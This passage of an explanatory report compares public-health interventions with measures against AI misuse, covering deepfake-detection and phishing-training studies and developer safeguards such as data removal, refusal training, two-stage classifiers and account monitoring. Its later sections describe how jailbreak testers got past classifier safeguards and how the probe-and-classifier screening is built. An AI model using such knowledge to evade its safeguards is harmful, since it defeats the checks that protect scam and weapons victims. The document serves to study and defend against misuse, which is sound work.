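Agency depends on resources that better-off people tend to have more of. They may find health information easier to follow, and are more likely to have the money for healthier food and the time to cook it. These small differences compound when a measure has several steps, because some people drop out at each one. Suppose that, in the leaflet example, well-off and poorer women receive the same leaflet, but 90 per cent of the well-off women get through each step, compared with 80 per cent of the poorer women. After one step the gap is 10 percentage points. After five steps, 59 per cent of the well-off women and 33 per cent of the poorer women are taking folic acid, a gap of 26 points.

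In *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues looked for this effect in 12 systematic reviews from high-income countries. In a review that drew on 18 studies, media campaigns against smoking widened the gap between social groups. A national campaign for folic acid also widened it. Free folic acid supplements narrowed it in one study, which makes sense because they remove the one step that depends directly on money. Higher tobacco prices narrowed the gap by income and occupation, though some results by education went the other way.

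Lorenc's team rightly calls its conclusion tentative. It also found that workplace smoking bans widened inequality, even though a ban looks like a low-agency measure. Perhaps a ban is low-agency only for non-smokers, who get cleaner air without doing anything, while smokers still have to do the hard work of quitting. Thomson and colleagues later reviewed much of the same field and judged the evidence on mass media campaigns against smoking to be inconclusive.

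In 2010, Lindsay McLaren and two co-authors disputed some critics' conclusion that population strategies in general worsen inequality. They argued that the criticism applies to measures that depend on individual agency, not to those that change people's surroundings. Sumar and McLaren (2011), in *Impact on social inequalities of population strategies of prevention for folate intake*, compared information campaigns with compulsory fortification. They found "some support" for the idea that fortification was less likely to widen inequality, but warned that the studies measured different outcomes in countries with very different politics and economies.

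The evidence is more mixed than McLaren's argument suggests. Thomson and colleagues report that, of the five fortification studies in that review, two found that inequality fell and three found largely unfavourable effects on absolute inequality. In favour of fortification, *Promotion of folate for the prevention of neural tube defects* found that women who missed the message and took no supplements were more likely to smoke and to have an unplanned pregnancy, but neither trait was associated with how much folate women got from fortified food.

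Other low-agency measures don't always favour the poor either. Cutting salt in manufactured food made no difference to inequality between social classes in the one study that Thomson's team found. London's 20 mph zones reduced cycling casualties, but less so in deprived areas. Asking little of each person therefore removes one cause of unequal protection, but protection can still be unequal if a measure works better in some places than in others.

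*Identifying evidence to support action to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in health* (2023) found that most attempts to reduce health inequality still focus on individual behaviour.

### When education works, or is needed anyway

Some educational programmes succeed because someone else takes over the difficult steps. Staff at Scottish nurseries supervised five-year-olds brushing their teeth every weekday and gave out fluoride toothpaste for use at home. The children learned a habit without their parents having to read a leaflet first. Thomson and colleagues report that tooth decay fell sharply while the programme ran.

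Giving extra help to the people a general campaign misses can also work. In the Netherlands, a national folic acid campaign widened the gap between social groups, but the gap stayed about the same where a local campaign for poorer women ran alongside it. General campaigns do not always widen the gap, since Britain's campaign for five portions of fruit and vegetables a day had a favourable effect on inequality without such extra help.

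Education may be the only measure available. Frieden gives the example of trained peer counsellors advising men who have sex with men on how to reduce their HIV risk. He adds that advice to use condoms works better once condoms are easy to get. Here the low-agency measure, making condoms easy to get, helps the high-agency one, advising people to use them. Adams and colleagues suggest that a low-agency measure can also help through publicity, if public discussion of fortified flour prompts more women to read about supplements.

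In Britain, fortifying flour with folic acid is meant to support the advice to take supplements, not replace it, so the Food Standards Agency still tells women who are trying to conceive to take them. Fortification is estimated to reduce neural tube defects by 20 per cent, which leaves most to be prevented in some other way, if they can be prevented at all.

### The objection about choice

Opponents of low-agency measures complain that they take decisions away from people. Fluoridation, limits on artificial trans fats and bans on smoking in public have all provoked such disputes. Adams and colleagues reply that few people choose their food freely anyway, because habit, price and what shops stock strongly influence them. Poor parents often know what their children should eat but can't afford it, so a subsidy would give them more choice. Adams and colleagues also note that people in England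 became more accepting of the smoking ban once it was in force.

These replies are only partly convincing. An existing constraint on a choice doesn't justify adding another, and a subsidy is an unusually easy case. A better answer is to let people opt out. Anyone in Britain who doesn't want added folic acid can buy wholemeal, gluten-free or spelt flour, and manufacturers must list the vitamin among the ingredients. Avoiding it takes some effort, but most people who have no view either way are protected.

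The charge of paternalism applies differently to AI misuse. Limits on salt in bread usually restrict the same people they protect. Safeguards on a voice-cloning service restrict its users in order to protect other people, such as parents who might get a call faking their daughter's kidnapping, and restricting misusers is their purpose. A smoke-free workplace is therefore a closer comparison than a salt target.

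Developer safeguards still limit the liberty of legitimate users, such as a radio dramatist whose request looks like a scammer's. Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, recommends public health ethics for conflicts between individual and collective interests, because medical ethics developed around the relationship between one doctor and one patient. Public health ethics seems a sensible source of principles, but someone still has to decide how many legitimate requests may be refused to prevent one fraud.

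### Where AI measures fall on the two scales

Adams's team designed its scales with diet in mind, so placing AI measures on them takes some judgement. The grid below covers only the agency that a measure requires of potential targets.

| | Population end | High-risk end |
|---|---|---|
| **Low agency** | Default model safeguards | Vetted access for specialists |
| **High agency** | General awareness campaigns | Coaching for older adults |

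Default safeguards apply to every request, and the person targeted doesn't need to know that the model exists. Awareness campaigns are equally broad, but they work only if every step after the broadcast succeeds.

Coaching is aimed at people the organisers believe are at special risk. It takes a lot of effort from a pensioner, who has to turn up, practise and remember, but a good coach can do some of the work, as the Scottish nursery staff did. For example, she might save the family's numbers in the pensioner's phone and rehearse hanging up and calling back with the pensioner until it feels normal.

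Vetted access is an awkward case because it singles out potential misusers rather than potential targets. It belongs at the high-risk end because it restricts only the few functions that could do the most harm and leaves ordinary users alone. Targets don't have to do anything. The agency demand falls instead on specialists, who have to fill in forms and wait. They are better able to meet it, though the process may be much more trouble for a small security firm than for a large one.

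A safeguard that moves the effort away from targets can still let some misuse through. Consider a campaign for family code words, again with invented numbers. A person must hear the advice, see the point of it, agree a word with relatives, remember it and use it during the call. If a fifth drop out at each step, 33 per cent are protected. The safeguard in the first section's example prevented 30 per cent of scam calls, after allowing for substitution. The code word does slightly better, provided it always works for those who use it.

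That comparison probably overstates how well the code word would work. A scammer works hard to stop his target from thinking of it, whereas nobody is trying to make a pregnant woman forget her folic acid. If half of the people who get as far as the call then fail to use the code word, the campaign protects about 20 per cent and the safeguard protects more. The earlier losses are hard to observe. An employer can count how many staff finish a course on phishing (fraud by deceptive email), but hardly anyone will know how many families agreed on a code word.

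AI safeguards also have opponents, whereas nobody benefits from removing folic acid from flour. Frieden's second tier contains measures that benefit people unless they make an effort to avoid them. For an AI safeguard, the effort that matters is the misuser's effort to get around it. If he can switch to an unprotected model in five minutes, the safeguard hardly belongs near the base of the pyramid, however little effort it requires from the people he targets.

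### Exposures that nobody can decline

Education is most obviously useful to people who can decide whether and how to deal with AI. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) separates that situation from others with a distinction from air pollution research. Personal exposure occurs when people choose to use AI directly, such as by asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure comes from AI in the surroundings, such as an algorithm that ranks the news or helps decide an insurance claim, and it affects people whether or not they use AI themselves. A patient who has never opened ChatGPT may still wait longer in an emergency department because of a computer's assessment.

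Parikh's group writes mainly about health and ordinary uses of AI, but the distinction also applies to misuse. Nobody chooses to receive a cloned-voice call, to appear in a fake sexual image or to be a patient in a hospital when an attacker shuts down its computers. People can lower the odds a little, for example by keeping their voices and photographs off the internet, but this is a lot to expect of them, and it fails if a relative posts a video they appear in.

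Parikh and colleagues match regulation to ambient exposure, and behaviour and education to personal exposure. That division is too simple for misuse, because people who can't decline an exposure may still be able to prevent the harm. A cloned-voice call and a fake sexual image are both ambient exposures, but only the call leaves the target a decision that education could improve. Parikh's team accepts that the two kinds of exposure can be hard to separate even in ordinary life, since a person scrolling through health videos has chosen to watch but hasn't chosen what the algorithm shows her.

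The distinction also matters for education delivered through AI products, which reaches only people who use them. In a survey of 1,163 American adults that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73 per cent of those who had not finished high school said they rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree or more. A chatbot that checks suspicious messages would miss most of the less educated group unless they started using AI more, but scammers with cloned voices could still reach them by phone.

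## Whether training makes people harder to deceive

Folic acid lowers the risk for a woman who takes it on time, even if she has forgotten the rest of the leaflet. A course on AI scams has no equivalent to the tablet, and a person can finish every lesson on cloned voices and still believe the next one she hears. In the first section's formula, people who drop out lower r, the share of targets whom education reaches. Lessons people can't use under pressure lower e, the fraction by which education cuts their chance of falling for a scheme.

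Evidence on whether training makes people harder to deceive comes mainly from experiments in which people try to tell real pictures and recordings from AI-made ones, and from employers who send fake phishing emails to their own staff. The experiments give more encouraging results, partly because participants are looking for fakes.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of answers a person gets right, but suspicion alone can raise it. If two-thirds of the pictures in a test are fake, someone who calls every picture fake scores 67 per cent without looking at any of them. Psychologists therefore count hits and false alarms separately. The hit rate is the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that the same person calls fake. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

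**d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)**

Z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Z(50%) is 0, Z(80%) is 0.84 and Z(20%) is −0.84. A person who catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 20 per cent of real items has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. Someone who flags 80 per cent of everything catches just as many fakes but has a d′ of 0. A course can raise the hit rate by making people better at telling fakes from real items or by making them distrust everything, but only the first raises d′.

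### What people notice without training

In 2024 Diel and colleagues pooled the results of 56 papers on fake pictures, video, audio and text. Untrained people gave the right answer 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With help such as training, people were right about 65 per cent of the time. These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the generators that made the fakes are at least two years old.

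People still tell fake voices from real ones better than chance, but they often mistake real voices for fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared a new listening test with one from 2021. Listeners in 2021 caught 72.9 per cent of the fakes and recognised 72.7 per cent of the genuine recordings. In the new test they caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes but recognised only 64.1 per cent of the genuine recordings. Calculated from these averages, d′, a measure of how well listeners distinguish fake from real, fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. Listeners seem to have kept up with better fakes only by doubting more real recordings. The two tests used different listeners, so some of the change may have other causes.

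In another experiment, for *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. When the whole recording was synthetic, they did worse than chance. They still rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as expressiveness and clarity, so they apparently heard a difference without recognising what it meant. The study was small and its task unusual, and its result isn't directly comparable with the 71 per cent. But it suggests that a training course might be able to teach people what that difference means.

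Training people to detect AI-generated voices has achieved little so far. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2023 online experiment in which listeners caught about 73 per cent of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. According to the survey, short lessons on what to listen for also bring modest gains and leave much of the problem unsolved.

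All such percentages depend on which fakes the researchers choose. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of videos made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, screened the clips for realism, tested 58 real and AI-made ones on 100 people, and kept 42. The same viewers could have scored higher or lower on a different selection. The study's main finding was that people who overestimated their ability to spot AI-made videos were more likely to say they would share the videos they saw. This correlation can't show that overconfidence causes sharing, but it is a reason to check whether a course makes people better at spotting fakes or only more confident.

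### Teaching people what to look for

Most of the good evidence on training concerns still pictures. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) gave 1,200 Americans one of five short lessons or no lesson, then showed each person ten fake and five real pictures. People without a lesson caught 61 per cent of the fakes. A written list of common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, raised this to 69 per cent, and adding an example picture for each error raised it to 74 per cent. The other three lessons were a game, ten rounds of practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work, and none of them made a significant difference.

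Geissler and her co-authors conclude that the lessons did not make people more suspicious of real photographs, but their evidence for this is weak. People who saw the illustrated list recognised 80 per cent of the real photographs, compared with 84 per cent in the control group, and the statistical test for "no meaningful difference" was inconclusive. On these averages, the list made people slightly better at telling real pictures from fake ones (d′ rose from about 1.28 to 1.49), but roughly nine points of the 13-point gain in detecting fakes came from a greater readiness to call any picture fake.

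It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Two weeks later, none of the trained groups did significantly better than the control group. When Geissler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 people, those who had seen the illustrated list still caught 78 per cent of the fakes after two weeks, compared with 69 per cent in the control group. The game worked better than in the first experiment, but its players also recognised fewer real photographs (75 per cent, compared with 83).

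Recognising a fake doesn't always stop people from sharing it. In the first experiment, people who had seen the illustrated list would have shared 6 per cent of the fakes they recognised, compared with 15 per cent in the control group, but this effect did not appear when the experiment was repeated. Confidence was also a poor guide to skill. The people who practised with feedback reported the most confidence of any group and caught the fewest fakes, though neither difference from the control group was statistically significant.

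Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested whether it helps to teach people the typical features of one generator's images. They randomly assigned 524 people to one of five image generators and to one of two courses. The general course had a five-minute video and ten practice questions about errors common to all five generators. The specific course had a video of one to three minutes and five questions about the generator the person would be tested on. The table gives accuracy when people judged one face at a time.

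| Generator | General course: before → after | Specific course: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

Faces from newer generators were sometimes easier to spot. Those from StyleGAN2, the oldest generator, fooled people almost half the time, while those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 fooled them only about one time in nine. Guo and colleagues think this is because newer generators make people look too perfect, which viewers notice at once, while older ones leave small flaws in skin and earrings that are easy to miss. Someone misusing a generator can still ask for a less perfect face, or make many and send the most ordinary one.

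The general course did not improve accuracy on GPT-5 faces and made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion faces. It taught them to look for errors that also appeared, or seemed to appear, in real photographs, so they mistook more real faces for fakes. The specific course had no significant effect of this kind. By chance, the specific GPT-5 group started with higher accuracy, at 82 per cent rather than 75, but it also improved more.

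The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The comparison between the two courses doesn't have this weakness, because practice would have helped both groups. Five months later 342 people came back, and accuracy had not fallen significantly in any of 20 comparisons. This is more encouraging than the result after two weeks in Geissler's first experiment, perhaps because people had longer lessons and practised what they learned. Those who came back may also have been more interested than the rest.

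People who took the specific course took the test on the generator they had just studied, but someone looking at a stranger's profile picture doesn't know which generator made it, or whether any did. They would have to learn the telltale signs of every popular generator, and study each new generator that developers release. The GPT-5 faces came from a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced.

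Training may also make professionals harder to deceive, though by less than the overall gain in accuracy suggests. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) had 32 US government analysts judge 40 pictures, attend a 30-minute presentation and judge 40 more. They report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent, and that most of the gain came from recognising real photographs.

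That 9-point figure mostly reflects picture set A being easier than set B, because it compares two groups that both had the training. Half of the analysts judged set A before the training and set B afterwards, the other half did the reverse, and the 9 points are the difference between the two groups' improvements. The paper's own regression results allow a fairer comparison. Accuracy on set A was 72 per cent among untrained analysts and 78 per cent among trained ones, and on set B it was 68 and 73 per cent, so training raised accuracy by 5 or 6 points. By the same method, accuracy rose from about 78 to 86 per cent on AI-made pictures and only from 64 to 67 per cent on real ones, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

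Sensitivity (d′) did improve, rising by 0.36 in a calculation that avoids the problem by averaging over both orders. But Kamali and colleagues had no untrained group in the second round, so practice on the first 40 pictures may account for some of the gain.

### When fakes are rare

At least half of the pictures in these experiments were fake, but most of what people see and hear in ordinary life is still genuine. This makes even someone who is good at spotting fakes unreliable. Suppose that one item in 100 is fake, and that a person catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 20 per cent of real items, which is slightly better than people managed with Geissler's illustrated list. She would judge 10,000 items as follows:

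| | She calls it fake | She calls it real |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake items | 80 | 20 |
| 9,900 real items | 1,980 | 7,920 |

Only 80 of her 2,060 alarms are right, or about 4 per cent. If half the items had been fake, as in a typical experiment, 80 per cent of her alarms would have been right. For the same reason, a detector that looked for misusers among a million accounts would flag mostly innocent people.

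Even with better training, most alarms could still be false. If someone correctly judged 94 per cent of fakes and 94 per cent of real items, roughly the best result for GPT-5 faces, about 86 per cent of the items she flagged as fake would be real. For half of her flags to be right while she caught 80 per cent of fakes, she could wrongly flag only 0.8 per cent of real items. That requires a d′ of about 3.2, nearly twice the 1.68 in the example.

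False alarms also do harm. A mother who wrongly decides that her daughter's voice is fake may hang up when her daughter really has crashed the car. A person whose suspicions are wrong 25 times out of 26 will probably stop acting on them, which leaves her as vulnerable to deception as she was before the course.

But the share of fakes depends on the situation, and it may be tiny among all the phone calls a person gets but quite large among calls in which a sobbing relative needs a wire transfer within the hour. If half of those urgent calls are fraudulent, the same listener's alarms are right 80 per cent of the time. A target can therefore learn more from what the caller wants than from how the caller sounds, and better voice cloning doesn't make the request itself more convincing.

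### What trained staff do with phishing emails

People in an experiment know that some of the pictures are fake, but a nurse reading email between patients is thinking about something else. Phishing training provides the best evidence on how people behave when they are distracted, because employers can send harmless imitations of phishing emails and record who clicks. The results don't depend on whether a person or AI writes the emails, and a criminal who uses AI still needs somebody to click.

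*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyses a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation. The trial covered 19,789 employees over eight monthly rounds in 2023 and used ten different fake emails. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in a fake email saw training, which was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to that email. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

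On average, the click rate among trained staff was only 1.7 percentage points lower than among untrained staff. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while almost 31 per cent fell for one about vacation policy. By the end of the eighth round, 56 per cent of all staff had clicked at least once. If AI helps a criminal replace a poor email with a good one, the increase in clicks could easily exceed the reduction from training.

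The effect was small partly because the training reached few people. Only staff who clicked saw a training page, about a tenth of the workforce in a typical round. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. The organisation also required everyone to take a yearly security course, but people who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

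In the most hopeful result, staff who completed an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to fail later tests than staff who received one but did not finish it. Those who finished may simply have been more careful people. Ho and colleagues reply that careful people should also have been more likely to complete the pages of tips, yet staff who completed those did no better afterwards, and staff who completed several did worse. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because completing an interactive exercise required answering every question, which may have selected for patience in a way that scrolling to the bottom of a page did not.

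The trial gives a direct estimate of r·e, the benefit of education in the first section's formula, because it compared whole groups, including people who never saw a training page. Staff in the trained groups were about 9.5 per cent less likely to click. A safeguard that stopped a fifth of phishing attempts would prevent about 10 per cent if half of the blocked misusers switched to other tools. Even if everyone completed an interactive exercise, and the 19 per cent was entirely due to what they learned, a safeguard would have to prevent only a fifth of attempts to have a larger effect than education.

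An earlier trial had more discouraging results. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and also had an untrained control group. Employees who received a training page after clicking went on to fail more tests than those who received nothing.

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which part of the training matters. Working with a large Swiss company, they randomly divided 4,554 employees into nine groups and sent each employee three fake emails. Some employees who entered their login details got a training page. Others got only an email warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. People in the control group never learned that they had failed.

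Among those who failed at least once, 7.9 per cent of the control group (about ten people) entered their details all three times, compared with 0.7 per cent of those who got the training page (one person) and 1.5 per cent of those who got the warning (two people). With so few people, the exact percentages mean little. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder and not from the lesson, which few people read. But the warning was also a threat, because it was copied to the employee's manager. The trial suggests that the lesson adds little, but it can't separate the effect of a reminder from the effect of fear.

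Some of the 25 employees interviewed had taken the training page as a sign that the company's IT department had just stopped a real attack. This misunderstanding may explain the harm in the earlier trial, since people who believe that may click more freely next time.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit. The study followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Training was compulsory, and anyone who failed a test had to finish a short course before returning to normal work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5 per cent in January to about 4.2 per cent by the end of the year, which the paper reports as a 52 per cent reduction.

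But Tóth and colleagues had no untrained control group. Their emails also varied greatly in how convincing they were, from a fake notice about a work task that fooled 36 per cent of recipients to a delivery notice that fooled nobody. If the more convincing emails happened to come early in the year and the less convincing ones late, the rate would fall even if nobody learned anything. The lowest rate, 2.8 per cent, came in August, when many staff were on holiday.

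The paper also reports that about 70 per cent of employees who fell for one email never fell for another, and attributes this to the immediate feedback. Chance alone would produce a similar figure. Employees received about ten emails each and fell for 5.1 per cent of them. If every employee had the same 5.1 per cent chance each time and learned nothing, about 78 per cent of those who fell for any would fall for exactly one.

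Better evidence for the training is that new employees accounted for about a quarter of the failures, though they were less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods. They had received less training than their colleagues, but they also knew less about what a normal email from their new employer looked like. The Swiss trial found no significant benefit from enforcing training among the employees who failed most often, though compulsory training may well work better than a page that people can close. Judging by the trials with control groups, the usual training reduces clicking slightly, if at all.

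### Whether older people need different training

Age does not reliably predict who will be fooled, though families and charities often aim scam advice at older people. In one study covered by the survey of AI-generated voices, older listeners were more likely to mistake a fake voice for a real one, but *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* found little connection with age. Before training, people aged 18 to 24 did better with Guo's fake faces than older groups did, but the training helped people of different ages about equally. These studies recruited people who take part in online experiments, so the older participants were probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age.

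In 2025 Reuters ran a test closer to a real scam, sending AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers. About 11 per cent clicked on a link. This shows that such emails can work on older people, but the test had no younger group for comparison, and about the same proportion of working adults clicked in a typical round at UC San Diego Health. Reuters also didn't train anyone, so its test can't show whether a course would have helped.

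Older people who have more savings to lose, or who live alone with nobody to consult, may still deserve extra help even if they are no easier to deceive than younger people.

### Habits that do not depend on spotting the fake

The strongest argument for user literacy is that it can teach habits that work however good the fake is. A mother who hangs up and calls her daughter's usual number doesn't have to rely on her ability to tell real from fake, which the experiments measure as d′. A scammer who can copy the daughter's voice still can't easily intercept a call to her phone.

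With this habit, false alarms also do little harm. Suppose one in 100 urgent calls for money is a fraud, one in ten untrained targets would pay, and each payment is $5,000. Calling back after all 100 calls takes perhaps 100 minutes and saves $500 on average. Ninety-nine of the checks are unnecessary, but a relative who really is in trouble still gets help.

People can follow a simple rule, such as calling back whenever someone asks for money, a password or secrecy, without judging whether a voice or face is real. More practice at examining faces might have helped the finance worker in Hong Kong whose colleagues on a video call were fakes, but with a fixed rule about large payments he would not have needed to judge the faces. His employer could have enforced such a rule by requiring a second person to confirm the payment through another channel.

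There is little direct evidence that teaching this habit prevents losses. None of the experiments and trials above measured whether people called back. Deborah Del Mastro and Angie McCaw both discovered the fraud by calling a relative, but only after they had paid. A course can't do much for someone who knows what to do but is too frightened to hang up.

If reminders matter more than lessons, as the Swiss phishing trial suggests, a short warning at the right moment may protect people better than an hour in a classroom. For example, a bank could ask a customer withdrawing a large sum for a relative whether she has called that relative on the usual number. She would still have to make the call, but she would not have to remember the advice by herself.

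Some kinds of checking can backfire. Kamali's team cites 2024 research by Aslett and others in which people who searched online to verify false news sometimes became more likely to believe it. A search can lead to more pages that repeat the falsehood. Calling a number already saved in the phone is safer because the misuser doesn't control who answers. A number the caller has just supplied lacks that protection and shouldn't be used for checking.

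Software can do some checks without any effort from the target. A password manager fills in a password only on the website where it belongs, so it won't fill it in on a copy of that site, however convincing the copy looks. Ho's team suggests that organisations with limited money may get more from such tools than from further training. But these tools are useless against a request for cash, and people sometimes copy the password into the fake site by hand.

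Education can also protect people who never received it, if those who notice a scam report it. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* gave its employees a way to report suspicious emails. Their reports let it detect new campaigns quickly, took little work to process and kept coming throughout the study. One employee's report can protect everyone who missed the email, if the company removes it from their inboxes in time. This works best when a scammer sends the same message to many people. When a scammer calls a mother using a clone of her daughter's voice, nobody else hears the call who could warn her.

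## What developer safeguards block, and what they miss

A developer can prevent a cloned-voice scam call only if something about the request, the account or the customer reveals the scammer. Coverage (c in the first section's formula) therefore varies greatly by type of misuse.

A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes developers' usual approach as defence in depth, in which a harmful request has to get past several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each independently miss 20 per cent of harmful requests, only 0.8 per cent get past all three. But a harmful request that appears innocent enough to get past one safeguard will often get past the others too. In the worst case, all three miss the same requests, and together they still miss 20 per cent.

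| Safeguard | What goes in | What it decides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data removal | Training documents and exercises | What the model can learn | Skills learned from harmless material |
| Refusal training | The conversation so far | Whether the model helps | Lies about who is asking and why |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | Whether to block an exchange | Harms outside the classifier's rules |
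| Account monitoring | A user's record over time | Whether to suspend or ban | Activity elsewhere, and misusers who need only a few requests |
| Vetted access | Evidence about an applicant | Who gets the riskiest functions | What approved users later do with the results |
| Marks on content | A finished text, picture or recording | Nothing, until someone checks | Content from tools that add no mark |

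### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The earliest safeguard is to keep dangerous documents out of the training data, though developers can't find every one in collections this large. Bengio and colleagues report that removal seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Making a weapon takes many specialised facts, so a few gaps may be enough to spoil the attempt, whereas a model can pick up insults almost anywhere.

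Hacking is complex too, but it overlaps with ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security content in its general data and to security exercises in the later stage where the model practises tasks. Before the launch, it removed both and kept the general coding exercises.

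Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. Each had three tries at exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The released model succeeded on 81.0 per cent of the tasks, and the other version on 90.5 per cent.

Developers rarely publish a comparison with and without a safeguard, and this one shows a small effect. The removal reduced the number of tasks the model solved by about a tenth. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent. The removal therefore offset fewer than ten of the 57 percentage points that the new training added.

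AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. By that standard, the model's score of 81 per cent may be acceptable, since DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, but it is still high for a model that anyone can download.

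One advantage of data removal over filters and bans is that its effect remains after someone downloads the model. Anyone who wants the missing skill has to train the model in it.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers can train a model to withhold dangerous knowledge. People or other models rate sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those rated highly, including refusals of harmful requests. The raters are sometimes inconsistent or wrong, and no set of examples covers everything users will ask.

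Misusers can also try again. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers who had ten tries at models released up to July 2025 succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be just under 7 per cent. A model could therefore block about 93 per cent of single tries and still fail to stop half of the people who made ten. Newer models may do better, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Coverage is based on whole attempts, each of which can include several tries, so it can be much lower than the share of requests that a model refuses.

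### Screening in two stages

Developers add classifiers because refusal training fails too often by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, trained its first generation of classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allowed help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

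*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which screens exchanges in two stages. As a language model works out each word, it produces a large set of numbers called activations. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns these numbers into a running score for how harmful the exchange appears to be. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation and can check every exchange.

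If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55 per cent and the classifier's at 45 per cent, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025 without letting it block anything. Of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 to the classifier, and the system would have refused five. An oversensitive probe is acceptable because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

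Anthropic also offered rewards to outside testers who could find a single method of getting the system to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, nobody found a method that produced answers to all eight that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, worked on more than five of the questions.

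One successful attack is too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. Testers had found 13 attacks of that seriousness against the previous generation in 695,000 attempts. At the same rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The new system is therefore probably harder to break than the old one, but this comparison isn't conclusive.

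Paid testers can also miss weaknesses that other people find. Nobody in the reward programme fully broke an intermediate version of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort. Developers have to keep repairing AI safeguards because people keep finding new ways round them.

Anthropic's more capable Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a similar result. Claims Journal (2026) reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal bypass. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Fable 5's safeguards catch a risky question about hacking, biology or chemistry, they pass it to a weaker model. A user whose harmless question is caught by mistake therefore still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

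All eight questions in the classifier test were about weapons, so the result is weak evidence of how well such a system would catch scams.

### Watching accounts and vetting customers

Account monitoring checks for patterns across a user's requests. One request for a frightened daughter's voice could be innocent, but forty in a week, each for a different daughter, are unlikely to be.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might respond to repeated suspicious requests. The developer temporarily suspends the user, then issues a warning and a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. The developer also checks identities, because a ban achieves little if the user can open another account within minutes.

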